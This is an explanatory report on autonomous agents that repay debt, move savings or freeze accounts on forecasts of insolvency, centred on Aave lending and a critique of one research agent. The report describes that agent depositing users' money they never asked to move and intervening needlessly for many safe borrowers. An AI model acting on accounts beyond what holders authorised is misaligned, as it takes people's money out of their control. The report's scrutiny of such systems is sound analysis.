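# AI agents that act on predicted insolvency: thresholds, mistaken interventions, human oversight and accountability

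## What it means to act on predicted insolvency

An automated agent acts on predicted insolvency when it repays a loan, moves savings, holds back a payment or freezes an account because a model forecasts that someone will soon be unable to pay their debts. Lenders estimated the risk of default long before they had computers, and they have always had ways to protect themselves once a borrower was in trouble. Software that acts on the estimate with no person in between is newer. It can prevent a loss that would cost far more to repair, but because it acts before the loss happens, some of the losses it acts against would never have happened.

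In this report, an agent is software that observes an account, chooses an action and carries it out without a person ordering that action. The operator is the firm or organisation that runs the agent, and the account holder is the person or business whose money or debt the agent acts on. A protective intervention is any action on an account meant to prevent a predicted loss, from sending an alert to selling someone's assets. Some researchers define agents more narrowly. Spadea and Seneviratne (2026), whose *From Risk to Rescue* presents a system for rescuing endangered loans, call a system agentic only if it also simulates the results of possible actions before it picks one. Under the broader definition used here, a program that repays 500 dollars whenever a ratio falls too low is an agent, but a chat assistant that drafts the same repayment and waits for its user to confirm is not.

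### Three senses of insolvency

Insolvency is the inability to meet debts, and the law tests for it in two ways. Under *Insolvency Act 1986, Section 123* (1986), which applies to British companies, a court may find that a company cannot pay its debts as they fall due (cash-flow insolvency) or that its assets are worth less than its liabilities, including contingent and future ones (balance-sheet insolvency). New York law has similar tests. According to the New York State Senate's *Insolvency* (2020), a debtor is insolvent if debts exceed assets "at a fair valuation", and the law presumes that a debtor who has generally stopped paying debts on time is insolvent, unless the debts are in genuine dispute.

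One condition often occurs without the other. A business with valuable land and an empty bank account may fail to pay this month's wages. The opposite case came up in the UK Supreme Court's *BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited and others v Eurosail-UK 2007-3BL PLC* (2013). Eurosail had issued notes backed by mortgages, some of them not repayable until 2045, and it was still paying the interest in full while noteholders argued over whether it failed the balance-sheet test. Lord Walker cautioned that "balance-sheet" is a shorthand, since a properly prepared balance sheet may leave out some contingent assets or liabilities. He also observed that Eurosail's prospects depended on exchange rates, interest rates and the British economy, especially the property market. Judging whether assets will cover debts that fall due decades later therefore requires a forecast.

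In the third sense, which applies to secured lending, a loan is insolvent when its collateral falls below the value the lender requires, usually the debt plus some margin. Aave, a lending service whose loans supply much of the evidence on automated protection, describes its main risk measure as a reflection of "position solvency", meaning the solvency of the loan. A borrower with a million dollars in the bank can be insolvent in this sense but solvent in the other two. A model that predicts one kind of insolvency well may therefore predict the others poorly.

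### A loan on Aave

Aave is a protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that pools deposits from lenders and lends them to anyone who posts enough collateral. It has no loan officer and runs no check on income. *DeFi leverage* (2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares such loans to repurchase agreements, in which a borrower hands over securities for cash and later buys them back. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula that decides whether a loan is safe:

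health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The liquidation threshold is a percentage that Aave's governance sets for each kind of collateral. Suppose that a borrower deposits 10,000 dollars of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, with a threshold of 80%, and borrows 6,000 dollars of a stablecoin, a token designed to keep the value of one dollar. The health factor is 8,000 divided by 6,000, or 1.33. It falls with the price of ether. Leaving interest aside, the loan passes through these stages:

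| Fall in ether | Collateral (dollars) | Health factor | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1.33 | The loan begins |
| 17.5% | 8,250 | 1.10 | A common safety rule would trigger a repayment |
| 25% | 7,500 | 1.00 | Below this point, anyone may liquidate part of the loan |
| 28.75% | 7,125 | 0.95 | Anyone may liquidate all of it |
| 40% | 6,000 | 0.80 | The collateral is worth no more than the debt |

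Liquidation is the forced sale of the borrower's collateral to repay the loan. Just below a health factor of 1, a liquidator may repay half the debt, 3,000 dollars, and take the same value of ether plus a bonus. With a 5% bonus, the liquidator receives 3,150 dollars of ether, and the borrower keeps 4,350 dollars of ether against a debt of 3,000. The borrower's stake falls from 1,500 dollars to 1,350, a loss equal to 5% of the debt repaid but 10% of the stake before liquidation. If ether recovers the next day, the borrower gains nothing on the ether the liquidator took.

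In V3, the version of the protocol used for these figures, the limit of one half applies only while the health factor is above 0.95 and the collateral and the debt are each worth at least 2,000 dollars. Otherwise a liquidator may repay the whole debt, which at the same bonus would cost this borrower 300 dollars. A liquidator must also either clear the position or leave at least 1,000 dollars each of collateral and debt.

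Aave V4, a newer version, launched on 30 March 2026, according to The Block's *Aave V4 launches on Ethereum mainnet with 'hub-and-spoke' architecture* (2026). In V4 a liquidator normally repays only enough to lift the loan to a target health factor, and the bonus grows as the loan gets worse. Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* presents the change as a fix for over-liquidation in V3, where a liquidator could repay half the debt even if a smaller repayment would have been enough. Whether a given borrower does better depends on the target. For the main market at launch, LlamaRisk proposed a target of 1.24, to keep liquidations about as large as before. In the example, at a health factor of 1 and with the same 5% bonus, the liquidator would then repay 3,600 dollars and the borrower would lose 180, slightly more than under V3. This borrower would lose less than under V3 only if the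 target were below 1.16.

Aave Labs counts nearly 295,000 liquidations since the protocol began, worth over 3.3 billion dollars in total, an average of about 11,000 dollars each.

### Reacting to the present and reacting to a forecast

The simplest way to avoid liquidation is a fixed rule to repay some debt whenever the health factor falls below 1.1. In the example, the rule triggers when ether has fallen 17.5%, and repaying 1,050 dollars from the borrower's savings would restore the health factor to 1.33. Anyone can verify that the rule triggered correctly by checking whether the price had fallen that far.

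An agent that works from a forecast may act while the health factor is still 1.33, because its model predicts a high chance of liquidation in the coming days, yet leave another loan alone at 1.08. That can be sensible, since the same health factor can carry different risks for different loans. Aave declines to name a universally safe health factor, and notes that a lower one may be acceptable where the prices of collateral and debt tend to move together. Spadea and Seneviratne object to fixed rules mainly because such rules often respond too late when prices move fast. But if an agent responds earlier, based on a forecast, the account holder can no longer verify the trigger by looking at the account.

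A fixed rule also contains a forecast. Someone who chooses a threshold of 1.1 over 1.05 is guessing how far the market might fall before a repayment goes through. But they make that guess once, and the software applies it whether the market is calm or panicking.

Most protection tools in use are of the fixed kind. DeFi Saver's *How does Automation work* describes a typical arrangement, in which the borrower gives the company's smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) the right to adjust the loan, but only once a condition the borrower has chosen is met. If the system attempts a repayment before then, the transaction fails. DeFi Saver's *Automated Leverage Management* explains that the same feature repays debt when the position drops below one threshold and can also borrow more when it rises above another, for customers who want to keep a constant level of risk.

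DeFi Saver's *The role of Automation during mass liquidation events* reports 382 automatic repayments on Aave V3 during a selloff from 25 January to 9 February. This is the vendor's count of its own actions. The number of liquidations avoided is unknown, because nobody observed what would have happened to those loans without the repayments.

Language models are also used, though so far in a limited role. Chainlink Labs' *Automated Liquidation Protection* is a template that developers can copy and adapt. Every five minutes the program reads the loan's health factor, its distance from liquidation and market volatility. If the loan is too close to liquidation (18% in the sample settings), a language model selects and orders the defensive moves, such as adding collateral or repaying debt from reserves. Ordinary code then checks the plan against spending limits before any move is made. In the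 sample, no action may use more than 5,000 dollars, and 2,000 must stay in reserve. The language model therefore plans a response only after a fixed threshold has been crossed. The template shows that such a system can be built, but it is not evidence that anyone trusts one with real money.

### From an alert to closure

Protective interventions differ in how far they intrude on the account holder and in how easily someone can undo them. Roughly in order:

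| Intervention | Effect on the account | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | None; the holder learns of the risk | Nothing |
| Request for approval | None unless the holder agrees | A refusal |
| Top-up from the holder's own funds | Savings become collateral or pay off debt | A withdrawal or new borrowing, if the terms still allow it |
| Hold on one payment | One transfer waits | A release, though a missed deadline stays missed |
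| Freeze | No money leaves the account | A release, after which any unpaid bills remain |
| Forced sale | Assets turn into cash to repay debt | A purchase at the new price; fees and bonuses are gone |
| Closure | The loan or account ends | A fresh application, which the provider may refuse |

Size and duration can change this order. A bank that freezes the account that receives someone's wages may do more harm in a week than a liquidator does by taking a 150-dollar bonus. Some tools also fall between two rows. The Repay function described in DeFi Saver's *Liquidations on Aave* uses a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to clear debt with the borrower's own collateral. The borrower needs no spare cash and pays no bonus to a liquidator, but still ends up with less ether. This is in effect a sale that the borrower agreed to in advance, and the example's top-up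 from savings is milder.

Mild interventions need time to work. HeyElsa and Bankr, two services that plan transactions from a user's typed requests, usually ask for confirmation before they execute anything, so a slow reply delays the transaction. Even a prompt reply may come too late. Spadea and Seneviratne cite an analysis of a crash on Aave in which liquidators took collateral from 18 loans although the borrowers had tried to top them up. The network was so congested that the borrowers' transactions did not go through. The need for time is perhaps the best argument for acting on forecasts. With several days' warning, an alert may be enough, but at a health factor of 1.01 there is little left to do except repay immediately or sell.

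### Whom the agent serves

A protective intervention may protect someone other than the account holder. When a borrower configures DeFi Saver, the agent serves the borrower, so it should spend as little as possible and keep the ether if it can. In the example, such an agent has good reason to wait while a recovery is likely, because a late repayment costs no more than an early one as long as it arrives in time.

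The lenders on the same loan have lost nothing at a health factor of 1, because 7,500 dollars of ether still secures 6,000 dollars of debt. They risk a loss once the collateral no longer covers what the borrower owes. Morpho, another lending protocol, calls the unpaid remainder bad debt and counts it as a loss for the lenders in that market. An agent that served only lenders would therefore sell early, and the borrower would bear the cost of an unnecessary sale. Liquidation bots are the nearest existing example of such an agent. They work for their owners' profit, but the protocol offers them the bonus because their sales protect lenders from losses.

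The platform has its own financial interest in liquidations. When LlamaRisk drew up its settings for V4, it considered removing the protocol's liquidation fee and lowering the bonus to match, which would have left borrowers better off and liquidators no worse. It noted that the protocol would then earn less, and it proposed a fee of 10%. *V4 Spoke Liquidation Parameters*, a post on Aave's governance forum, also found that the configuration that gave collateral holders a better experience brought in less revenue and might make liquidations less reliable under stress. Less reliable liquidations would hurt lenders too, so a platform may have reasons besides its fees to resist gentler terms. But a platform that ran an agent to prevent liquidations would lose fee income each time the agent succeeded, so the borrower would have reason to ask who had set the agent's threshold.

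## Forecasting insolvency and acting on the forecast

An agent that acts before a loan's health factor has fallen needs an estimate of how likely liquidation is within a stated time. Some researchers calculate that estimate from price movements. Others, including Spadea and Seneviratne, learn it from the histories of earlier borrowers. Spadea and Seneviratne also use the forecast to choose a repayment or a deposit, and test on past data whether that action would have prevented the liquidation.

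### Forecasts from prices alone

The simplest estimate needs only the health factor and the volatility of the collateral. Belenko and Vosorov (2025), in *DeFi Liquidation Risk Modeling Using the Reflection Principle for Zero-Drift Brownian Motion*, treat the debt as constant and the price of the collateral as a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. Liquidation follows if the price touches a fixed lower level at any moment before the deadline. Once such a walk has touched the level, it is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of touching is twice the chance of finishing below. For a stablecoin loan backed by one kind of collateral, their result comes to:

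probability of liquidation = 2 × Φ(−ln(health factor) ÷ (σ × √t))

Here t is the time in years, σ is the yearly volatility, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The ether loan described earlier began with a health factor of 1.33. At a volatility of 80% a year, the figure Belenko and Vosorov use in their example, its chance of liquidation within seven days is 0.9%. At a health factor of 1.10, the chance is 39%, or 8.5% if volatility is only 40%. A fixed rule to repay at 1.10 therefore allows very different levels of risk in calm and turbulent markets.

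Belenko and Vosorov tested the formula only on simulated prices that follow the same assumptions, and even then the match was loose at short horizons. In one case the formula gives 5.4% over seven days, while their two simulations gave 3.6% and 4.2%, probably because a simulation that samples the price at intervals misses brief dips in between. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Performance Guarantees for Permissionless Lending*, allow for other patterns of price movement. They derive liquidation probabilities for a fixed-rate lending protocol they designed, and fit three distributions to Bitcoin's price history, two of which make extreme moves more likely than the normal distribution does.

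These calculations use no information about the borrower, so someone who adds collateral at every price dip has the same calculated risk as someone who has forgotten about the loan.

### Learning from earlier borrowers

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates the time until an event. Medical researchers use it to study the time from diagnosis to death, and lenders can use it to study the time from a loan to a default. Each record starts with an index event and ends with an outcome event, if one occurs. In *FinSurvival*, Green, Nie and colleagues (2025) built such records from transactions on Aave V2, an older version of the protocol. In one of their 16 data sets, the index event is a borrowing and the outcome event is a liquidation.

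Of 264,536 borrowings, 83% had not led to liquidation when the observation period closed. Statisticians call these records censored. Dropping them would discard most of the safe borrowers and make liquidation look far too common, while counting them as permanently safe would make it look too rare. Survival analysis uses each record for as long as it lasted, so a borrower whose record stops after 40 days without liquidation counts as having lasted at least 40 days. Liquidation is rare over short periods. In the version of the data that Green and colleagues prepared for yes-or-no prediction, it followed within about 17 days for 4.8% of borrowings, and for between 0.2% and 2.6% of records that began with another kind of transaction.

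The standard tool is the Cox proportional hazards model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those who have so far escaped it. The model splits it into two factors:

hazard for a user = baseline hazard × relative risk

The baseline hazard changes with time and is the same for every borrower. The relative risk depends on the borrower's characteristics. If one borrower's relative risk is three times another's, the hazard is three times as high at all times.

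The original Cox model computes relative risk from a weighted sum of characteristics, so it cannot easily capture combinations, such as heavy borrowing that is dangerous only in a falling market. In the tests by Green and colleagues, it did little better than guessing on 14 of the 16 tasks. Spadea and Seneviratne replace the weighted sum with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. Their data set holds 21.8 million records from Aave V3 on the Polygon blockchain, with 90 features for each. The features they name include how often a user has borrowed, how much the user has deposited in total, the number of recent liquidations in the market and the time of day, but not the health factor.

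A model of the same type came second in a forecasting contest that both authors helped to organise. *Benchmarking Temporal Web3 Intelligence* (Seneviratne, Spadea et al., 2026) describes the contest, in which entrants trained models on data up to July 2024 and forecast events over the following 13 months. The organisers scored them with the concordance index (C-index), which is the share of comparable pairs of users in which the one who reached the event sooner had the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The XGBoost-Cox entry averaged 0.849 over 16 tasks, only four of which concerned liquidation. The winner reached 0.914 using more than 10,000 features rebuilt from users' transaction histories, and made its largest gains on liquidations.

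A model can rank cases well by risk and still give poor probabilities. If it tripled every predicted hazard, its C-index would not change, but an agent that relied on its probabilities would act far too often. Such a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match observed frequencies. Seneviratne and colleagues acknowledge that their contest did not measure calibration or how accurately the entries predicted the time of an event.

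Other work on borrowers' behaviour has the same gap. According to *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), Palaiokrassas, Scherrers and colleagues (2024) predicted liquidations for 550,000 Ethereum addresses on 23 lending protocols and reached an AUC of 0.847. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wallet that was later liquidated had a higher score than a randomly chosen one that was not, so it also measures only how well the scores rank wallets. The forecasts also looked six months ahead, and a warning that a loan will probably fail within that time does little to help an agent decide whether to spend the borrower's savings today.

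### The return period

Spadea and Seneviratne turn relative risk into an absolute measure in three steps. They estimate the baseline hazard from the training data: at each moment when an event occurred, they divide the number of events by the summed relative risks of everyone still under observation, and they add up the results over seven days. They multiply that total by the user's own relative risk to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of the event within seven days is then 1 − e^(−H), and the return period is

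return period = 7 days ÷ probability of the event within 7 days

The term "return period" comes from the study of floods, where a hundred-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. A user with a 5% chance of liquidation within the week has a return period of 140 days, and a user with a 50% chance has one of 14 days.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the return period cannot be shorter than 7 days. Yet Spadea and Seneviratne illustrate the measure with a high-risk user whose return period is 2 days. Dividing the seven days by the cumulative hazard, and not by the probability, would give such a figure. The two calculations nearly agree when risk is low and separate when it is high, as the following invented values show:

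| Relative risk | Cumulative hazard over 7 days | Probability | Return period | 7 days ÷ hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 354 days | 350 days |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18.1% | 39 days | 35 days |
| 175 | 3.5 | 97.0% | 7.2 days | 2 days |

The slip does not change which of two events has the shorter return period, but it does mean that the number can't be read as a countdown. Two borrowers' loans, one almost certain to fail tomorrow and the other on Sunday, both have a return period of about a week.

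The same calculation gives return periods for four other events: a repayment, a deposit, a withdrawal and a new borrowing. The agent compares all five return periods, so all five models must be calibrated. If the liquidation model overstated its probabilities twofold and the repayment model did not, the agent would often wrongly conclude that liquidation was nearer than repayment. The events also affect one another, since a borrower who repays in full can no longer lose the collateral. Green and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not account for these competing risks. Spadea and Seneviratne forecast the competing events side by side, but their formula computes each probability from that event's hazard alone.

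### The trend score

A single forecast may jump because of one bad hour in the market, so the agent also looks at how the return period has moved. It computes a trend score for each of the five events:

trend score = (slope + 0.8 × acceleration − 0.6 × noise) × (1 + 0.3 × deviation)

The slope is the straight-line change in the return period over the window, divided by the standard deviation of the values. Acceleration is the slope in the later half of the window minus the slope in the earlier half. Noise is the scatter around the straight line as a fraction of the total scatter. Deviation is how far the latest value is from the average, as a fraction of the average. A low score is a warning because risk grows as the return period shrinks.

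As printed, the noise term makes the agent more likely to react to passing fluctuations, although Spadea and Seneviratne describe it as a filter against them. Noise lowers the score, and the agent treats the lowest score as a danger sign, so an erratic liquidation forecast is more likely to trigger an intervention than a steady one with the same slope.

The score also ignores the size of a change. Suppose that over four equally spaced readings the return period for repayment falls from 100 days to 80, 60 and 40, while the one for liquidation falls from 3,000 days to 2,998, 2,996 and 2,994. Both declines are linear, so dividing by the standard deviation gives both a slope of −2.7. The deviation term then shrinks the repayment score to −2.3, because the latest reading is far below its average, and leaves the liquidation score at −2.7. The agent would therefore treat a six-day fall from 3,000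 days as more serious than a 60-day fall from 100. Spadea and Seneviratne report that varying the weights left the predictions largely unchanged, with a stability score of 0.94, but a formula with the wrong sign can also give stable results. Their released code may differ from the printed algorithm.

### When the agent acts, and with how much

The agent classifies a user as at risk if liquidation has either the shortest return period or the lowest trend score of the five events. No particular probability of liquidation triggers this classification, because the agent compares liquidation with what the user would otherwise be expected to do.

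That makes the rule sensitive to how active a user is. A trader with a 40% chance of liquidation within the week and a 90% chance of making a repayment has return periods of 17.5 and 7.8 days for those events, so the return-period test raises no alarm. This is partly reasonable, since the trader may well rescue the loan unaided, but the repayment may also be too small or too late. An inactive user might have a 0.3% chance of liquidation and a 0.2% chance of each other event. The agent classifies this user as at risk because liquidation has the shortest return period, even though that period is more than six years. The trend test can also add false alarms. If all five scores moved at random with the same distribution, liquidation would have the lowest score one time in five.

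The agent either repays or deposits, depending on which the user seems likely to do sooner. This keeps its actions close to the user's habits but ignores which action protects the loan better for the same money. Wang and Yu remark that adding collateral may sometimes be more effective than repaying, but in the ether example it is less effective. The repayment of 1,050 dollars lifted the loan from 1.10 to 1.33, while depositing the same amount of ether would lift it only to 1.24. Reaching 1.33 would take a deposit of 1,750 dollars.

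To find the amount, the agent starts with the smallest unit of the currency, recalculates the five forecasts as though the user had already made the payment, and doubles the amount until liquidation no longer comes first on either test. Spadea and Seneviratne call the result the minimum viable intervention. Because the amount doubles each time, it can be more than the user needs to pay. If the agent starts at one cent and 700 dollars would be enough, it tries 655.36 dollars and then 1,310.72. If the user has only 1,000 dollars available, the agent stops there and recommends the full 1,000.

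The loop stops when the model's forecast changes, but the model was trained on observed borrower behavior rather than experiments. People who deposit a lot may differ from other borrowers in ways that also help them avoid insolvency. An extra deposit may therefore lower the predicted risk by more or less than it lowers the actual risk.

The printed algorithm recommends a deposit even when the user is not at risk, and it doesn't state an amount. Spadea and Seneviratne justify this as an efficient use of capital, presumably because deposits on Aave earn interest. For someone who needs the money for rent, the deposit would be a transfer they didn't request and that wasn't meant to protect them.

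### Replaying the past

Spadea and Seneviratne built a simulator of Aave V3 to estimate what a repayment or deposit would have changed. It reconstructs each user's collateral, debt and interest from recorded transactions and historical prices. At a chosen moment, they make two copies of the loan. The simulator replays the user's later transactions in both copies, but inserts the agent's action first in one of them. If only the copy without the action is liquidated, the action counts as a rescue.

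This design is good for isolating the effect of a payment, since each loan is compared with itself and prices are the same in both copies. It relies on the assumption that the borrower would have behaved the same way after the agent stepped in, which may be false.

The simulator also limits what the agent can spend. Looking up every user's wallet would have taken too many resources, so Spadea and Seneviratne infer the smallest balance that could have funded the user's recorded transactions and multiply it by 1.5. If the user lacks the right currency, the agent may draw on the user's largest holding in another currency. The agent also closes a loan when a partial repayment would leave a trivial remainder, because, they say, the protocol lets liquidators clear such remainders.

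They took their test cases from roughly 2023 and 2024. For ordinary sequences, such as a deposit followed by a withdrawal, they drew 300 cases at random for each pair of events. For sequences that ended in liquidation, they picked the 300 with the shortest time to liquidation. This produced 8,400 cases. They removed liquidations of negligible balances (typically under a dollar), liquidations that happened too fast for any transaction to go through, and apparent errors in which the user had no debt. That left 4,882 cases, and they do not say how many each exclusion removed.

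In the simulator, 1,693 of the 4,882 loans ended in liquidation without intervention. The agent prevented 1,470 of those liquidations, a rescue rate of 86.83%, and did not cause any loan to fail that would have survived without it. The predictive model was 69.11% accurate.

### How far the results go

The study shows that, in a simulator, money added at the moment the agent chose would have kept most of these loans solvent, but it does not show that the forecast was the reason. Spadea and Seneviratne compared the agent only with doing nothing, so they did not test their claim that it saves loans where static rules fail. The existing alternative is a bot that repays at a fixed threshold, such as a health factor of 1.1, and they did not run one on the same cases. A program that moved every user's whole wallet into the loan might match the agent's rescue rate without forecasting anything.

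The absence of worsened loans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent can only repay debt or deposit collateral. Repaying debt reduces the denominator of the health factor and depositing collateral increases the numerator, so both move the loan away from liquidation. The agent can still do harm in the simulator, for example by using up money the borrower would have needed for a larger repayment later, but it will rarely cause a liquidation, however poor its forecasts. Finding no worsened loans would be stronger evidence if the agent could also borrow, withdraw or exchange one kind of collateral for another.

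The measure also leaves out other kinds of harm. A borrower whose savings went into a loan that was never in danger counts as a success, because the loan survived. Spadea and Seneviratne don't report how much money the agent moved or how long it stayed tied up, even though one aim of the design was to spend as little as possible.

The accuracy figure can be used to estimate how often that happened, but the paper does not define accuracy. If it means the share of the 4,882 cases in which the model correctly predicted liquidation or no liquidation, the model was right about 3,374 times. That is about 185 more than a model that always predicted no liquidation, which would have been right 65.3% of the time because 3,189 loans survived without help.

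On the same reading, 1,508 predictions were wrong. If the agent moved money only for users it had flagged, it must have flagged all 1,470 whom it rescued, so it missed at most 223 of the loans that failed. At least 1,285 of the errors were then false positives, where the agent intervened on accounts that would not have become insolvent. That is about two in five of the safe borrowers, and nearly nine needless interventions for every ten rescues. If the agent instead followed the printed algorithm and made deposits for everyone, all 3,189 safe borrowers received one, and some of the rescues would have gone to users the model had not flagged.

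This happened in a sample where more than a third of the loans were heading for liquidation, many times the usual share. To make the test hard, Spadea and Seneviratne used their knowledge of the outcomes to choose the fastest liquidations, which left little time to act. But the sample also made endangered loans easier to find than they would be in use, where they are a few among many safe ones. Removing the liquidations that no transaction could have prevented is reasonable for judging the agent's decisions, but it excludes some certain failures, so customers would experience a lower rescue rate.

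The evidence may also be weaker than the number of cases suggests. In *DeFi Lending*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Chiu and Danisman (2026) found that liquidations on the Ethereum version of Aave V3 come in waves when collateral prices fall sharply. If the Polygon version behaves similarly, many of the 1,693 failures probably came from a handful of crashes. An agent that happened to do well in those crashes would have a high rescue rate but might still do badly in the next one.

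When the simulator liquidated loans only below a health factor of 1, it anticipated just 42.2% of real liquidations, because its reconstruction of the other loans still showed a health factor above 1. Spadea and Seneviratne attribute the gap to delayed price data and to price swings between the recorded transactions. They therefore raised the threshold, for example up to 1.10, the longer a user had gone without a transaction, which increased the share anticipated to 74.9%.

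A quarter of real liquidations thus remained unexplained, and the percentage does not measure how many simulated liquidations never took place. Some "rescued" loans may have needed no rescue. The margin may also have favoured the agent directly. If the simulator counts the agent's payment as a transaction by the user, the payment narrows the margin in only one of the two copies of the loan, and a payment of any size may prevent a simulated liquidation. A further check, in which six methods of detecting liquidations agreed in every case, does not settle this, because all six used the same reconstructed prices.

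The least supported claim is that the agent can distinguish genuine insolvency from the clearing of trivial balances. The researchers removed the trivial balances before the test, and the printed decision rule does not use loan size.

### What a field trial would add

Some of these doubts could be resolved without a trial. Spadea and Seneviratne have published their data, simulator and agent, so another group could run a fixed rule on the same 4,882 cases, count the money each method moves, and repeat the test on randomly chosen borrowers. It could also include Belenko and Vosorov's formula in the comparison, to find out whether 90 features about users and markets predict liquidation better than a health factor and volatility. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or a reply to the study.

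Running the model on live loans without letting it act would then test its calibration. If about 20% of the loans given a 20% chance of liquidation within a week were liquidated in that time, the return periods would be accurate. The test would put no borrower's money at risk.

Only a trial with real transactions can show whether the agent's payments arrive in time. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that an agent has to allow for delays and fees when it plans top-ups and repayments, while liquidators race one another to the same loans. The replay keeps fees at a standard level and leaves out the hopeless cases, but in a real crash fees rise, the network slows, and an agent with many customers would be trying to rescue a large share of them at once.

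A convincing trial would enrol ordinary borrowers before anyone knew how their loans would end, and assign them at random to the agent, to a fixed rule with the same spending limit, or to alerts alone. It would record liquidations, the money moved, and the payments that borrowers missed elsewhere. If 2% of loans under the fixed rule ended in liquidation during the trial and the agent halved that rate, each group would need about 2,300 borrowers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because liquidations cluster, that number would be too small if the trial fell in a quiet market.

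## How strong a forecast must be to justify action

Spadea and Seneviratne say an autonomous agent must decide, among other things, whether an intervention is economically justified. Their printed decision rule can't be used to decide this because it has no term for the cost of an intervention or a liquidation. With those two costs and an estimate of how often the intervention works, an operator can calculate how likely insolvency must be before the agent should act.

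### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an account becomes insolvent if the agent does nothing, and L the loss that insolvency would cause. Let e be the share of insolvencies that the intervention prevents, and K the cost of intervening. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Intervening costs K for certain, and it still leaves a share 1 − e of the insolvencies, so its expected cost is K + p × (1 − e) × L. Intervening is cheaper when

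p × e × L > K

and the action threshold, the probability above which the agent should intervene, is therefore

action threshold = K ÷ (e × L)

The ether borrower stands to lose 150 dollars in a liquidation. At the 87% rescue rate from Spadea and Seneviratne's simulation, intervening in a loan that is certain to fail saves 130.50 dollars on average. If the intervention costs 10 dollars in fees and inconvenience, the threshold is about 8%. At 40 dollars it is about 31%. At 200 dollars it would be 153%, and since a probability cannot exceed 100%, the agent should never intervene at that cost.

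The same result follows from the standard rule in machine learning for errors of unequal cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with one cost for each combination of decision and outcome. For a protective intervention, the table is:

| | Account would have stayed solvent | Account would have become insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | L |
| Intervene | K | K + (1 − e) × L |

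Elkan's threshold is the extra cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the extra costs of a false positive and a false negative. Each extra cost is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one in the same column. For a false positive, this is K. For a false negative, it is L − K − (1 − e) × L, which simplifies to e × L − K. Their sum is e × L, so the threshold is again K ÷ (e × L). Elkan also requires every wrong decision to cost more than the right one. A 200-dollar intervention doesn't meet this condition, because doing nothing is cheaper in both columns.

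Such a table is easy to fill in wrongly. Elkan gives the example of a well-known German credit dataset, whose published table lists a bank's cost as 0 for refusing a bad applicant and 1 for refusing a good one. The bank has the same cash after refusing either applicant, so the two entries should be equal. An agent would make the corresponding mistake if it counted the cost K for false positives but not for successful rescues. With e set to 1 for simplicity, the threshold would become K ÷ (K + L), and an agent that used it would spend 200 dollars to save 150 whenever the forecast exceeded 57%.

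Belenko and Vosorov's formula for the chance of liquidation within seven days turns these thresholds into health factors:

| Cost of intervening | Action threshold | Act below this health factor, 40% volatility | Act below this health factor, 80% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 8% | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 40 dollars | 31% | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 200 dollars | None | Never | Never |

The common rule to repay at 1.10 is therefore about right for this borrower if repaying costs 10 dollars and volatility is 40%. The figures depend heavily on e, which comes from a simulator. If an intervention prevented only half of liquidations, the threshold would rise to 13% at a cost of 10 dollars and to 53% at a cost of 40 dollars.

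### A threshold for each intervention

An alert may prevent few insolvencies, but it is almost no burden to the person who receives it. In a survey by Adams, Grubb and colleagues, bank customers did not find overdraft alerts distracting or annoying. Suppose that an alert takes up attention worth 20 cents to the ether borrower and prevents one liquidation in ten. It is then justified when the predicted chance of liquidation is above 1.3%, compared with 8% for a 10-dollar repayment that works 87% of the time.

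When an alert is also available, the repayment has to save more than the alert, not just more than doing nothing. At a probability of 8%, the alert saves an average of one dollar after its cost, while the repayment saves 44 cents. The repayment saves more only above about 8.5%. An agent with several possible interventions should therefore compare their net savings, and it will usually move to a harsher one at a somewhat higher probability than that intervention's own threshold.

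Thresholds also vary with the size of the loss. Elkan describes a bank deciding whether to approve or refuse a card payment. If it approves, it loses the whole amount on a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. If it refuses, it gains 20 dollars by stopping a fraud or loses 20 dollars by annoying an honest customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment if it exceeds 4%. The bank will therefore refuse many payments that are probably legitimate, which Elkan considers rational.

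The formula compares acting now with never acting, but an agent can often wait. Suppose a loan has a 10% chance of liquidation this week, and tomorrow's forecast has a one-in-five chance of rising to 40% and will otherwise fall to 2.5%. Making a repayment today, at a cost of 10 dollars, saves about 3 dollars on average after costs. Waiting, and making the repayment only if the forecast rises, saves about 8.40 dollars, provided the loan survives until tomorrow and the repayment still works as well. Waiting would be worse only if the delay cut the repayment's effectiveness from 87% to below 42%, which can happen in a crash, when the network is congested. In an ordinary week, an agent that acts as soon as the forecast passes the break-even probability will often act too soon.

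### When insolvency is rare

Operators often judge a detector by the share of insolvencies it catches and the share of sound accounts it wrongly flags. Neither figure gives the chance that a flagged account will fail, which also depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that would become insolvent without intervention. Take a detector that catches 80% of insolvencies and wrongly flags 10% of sound accounts, and apply it to 10,000 accounts:

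| Base rate | Insolvencies flagged | Sound accounts flagged | Flags that are right | Net saving per flag if K = 10 | Net saving per flag if K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7% | 2,776 | 653 | 81% | 96 dollars | 66 dollars |
| 4.8% | 384 | 952 | 29% | 28 dollars | −2 dollars |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | −0.24 dollars | −30 dollars |

The first base rate comes from Spadea and Seneviratne's test cases, and the second is the share of Aave V2 borrowings that led to liquidation within about 17 days. The detector is equally good in all three rows. But at a base rate of 1%, only 7.5% of its flags are right, which is just below the 8% threshold, so even a 10-dollar intervention loses money.

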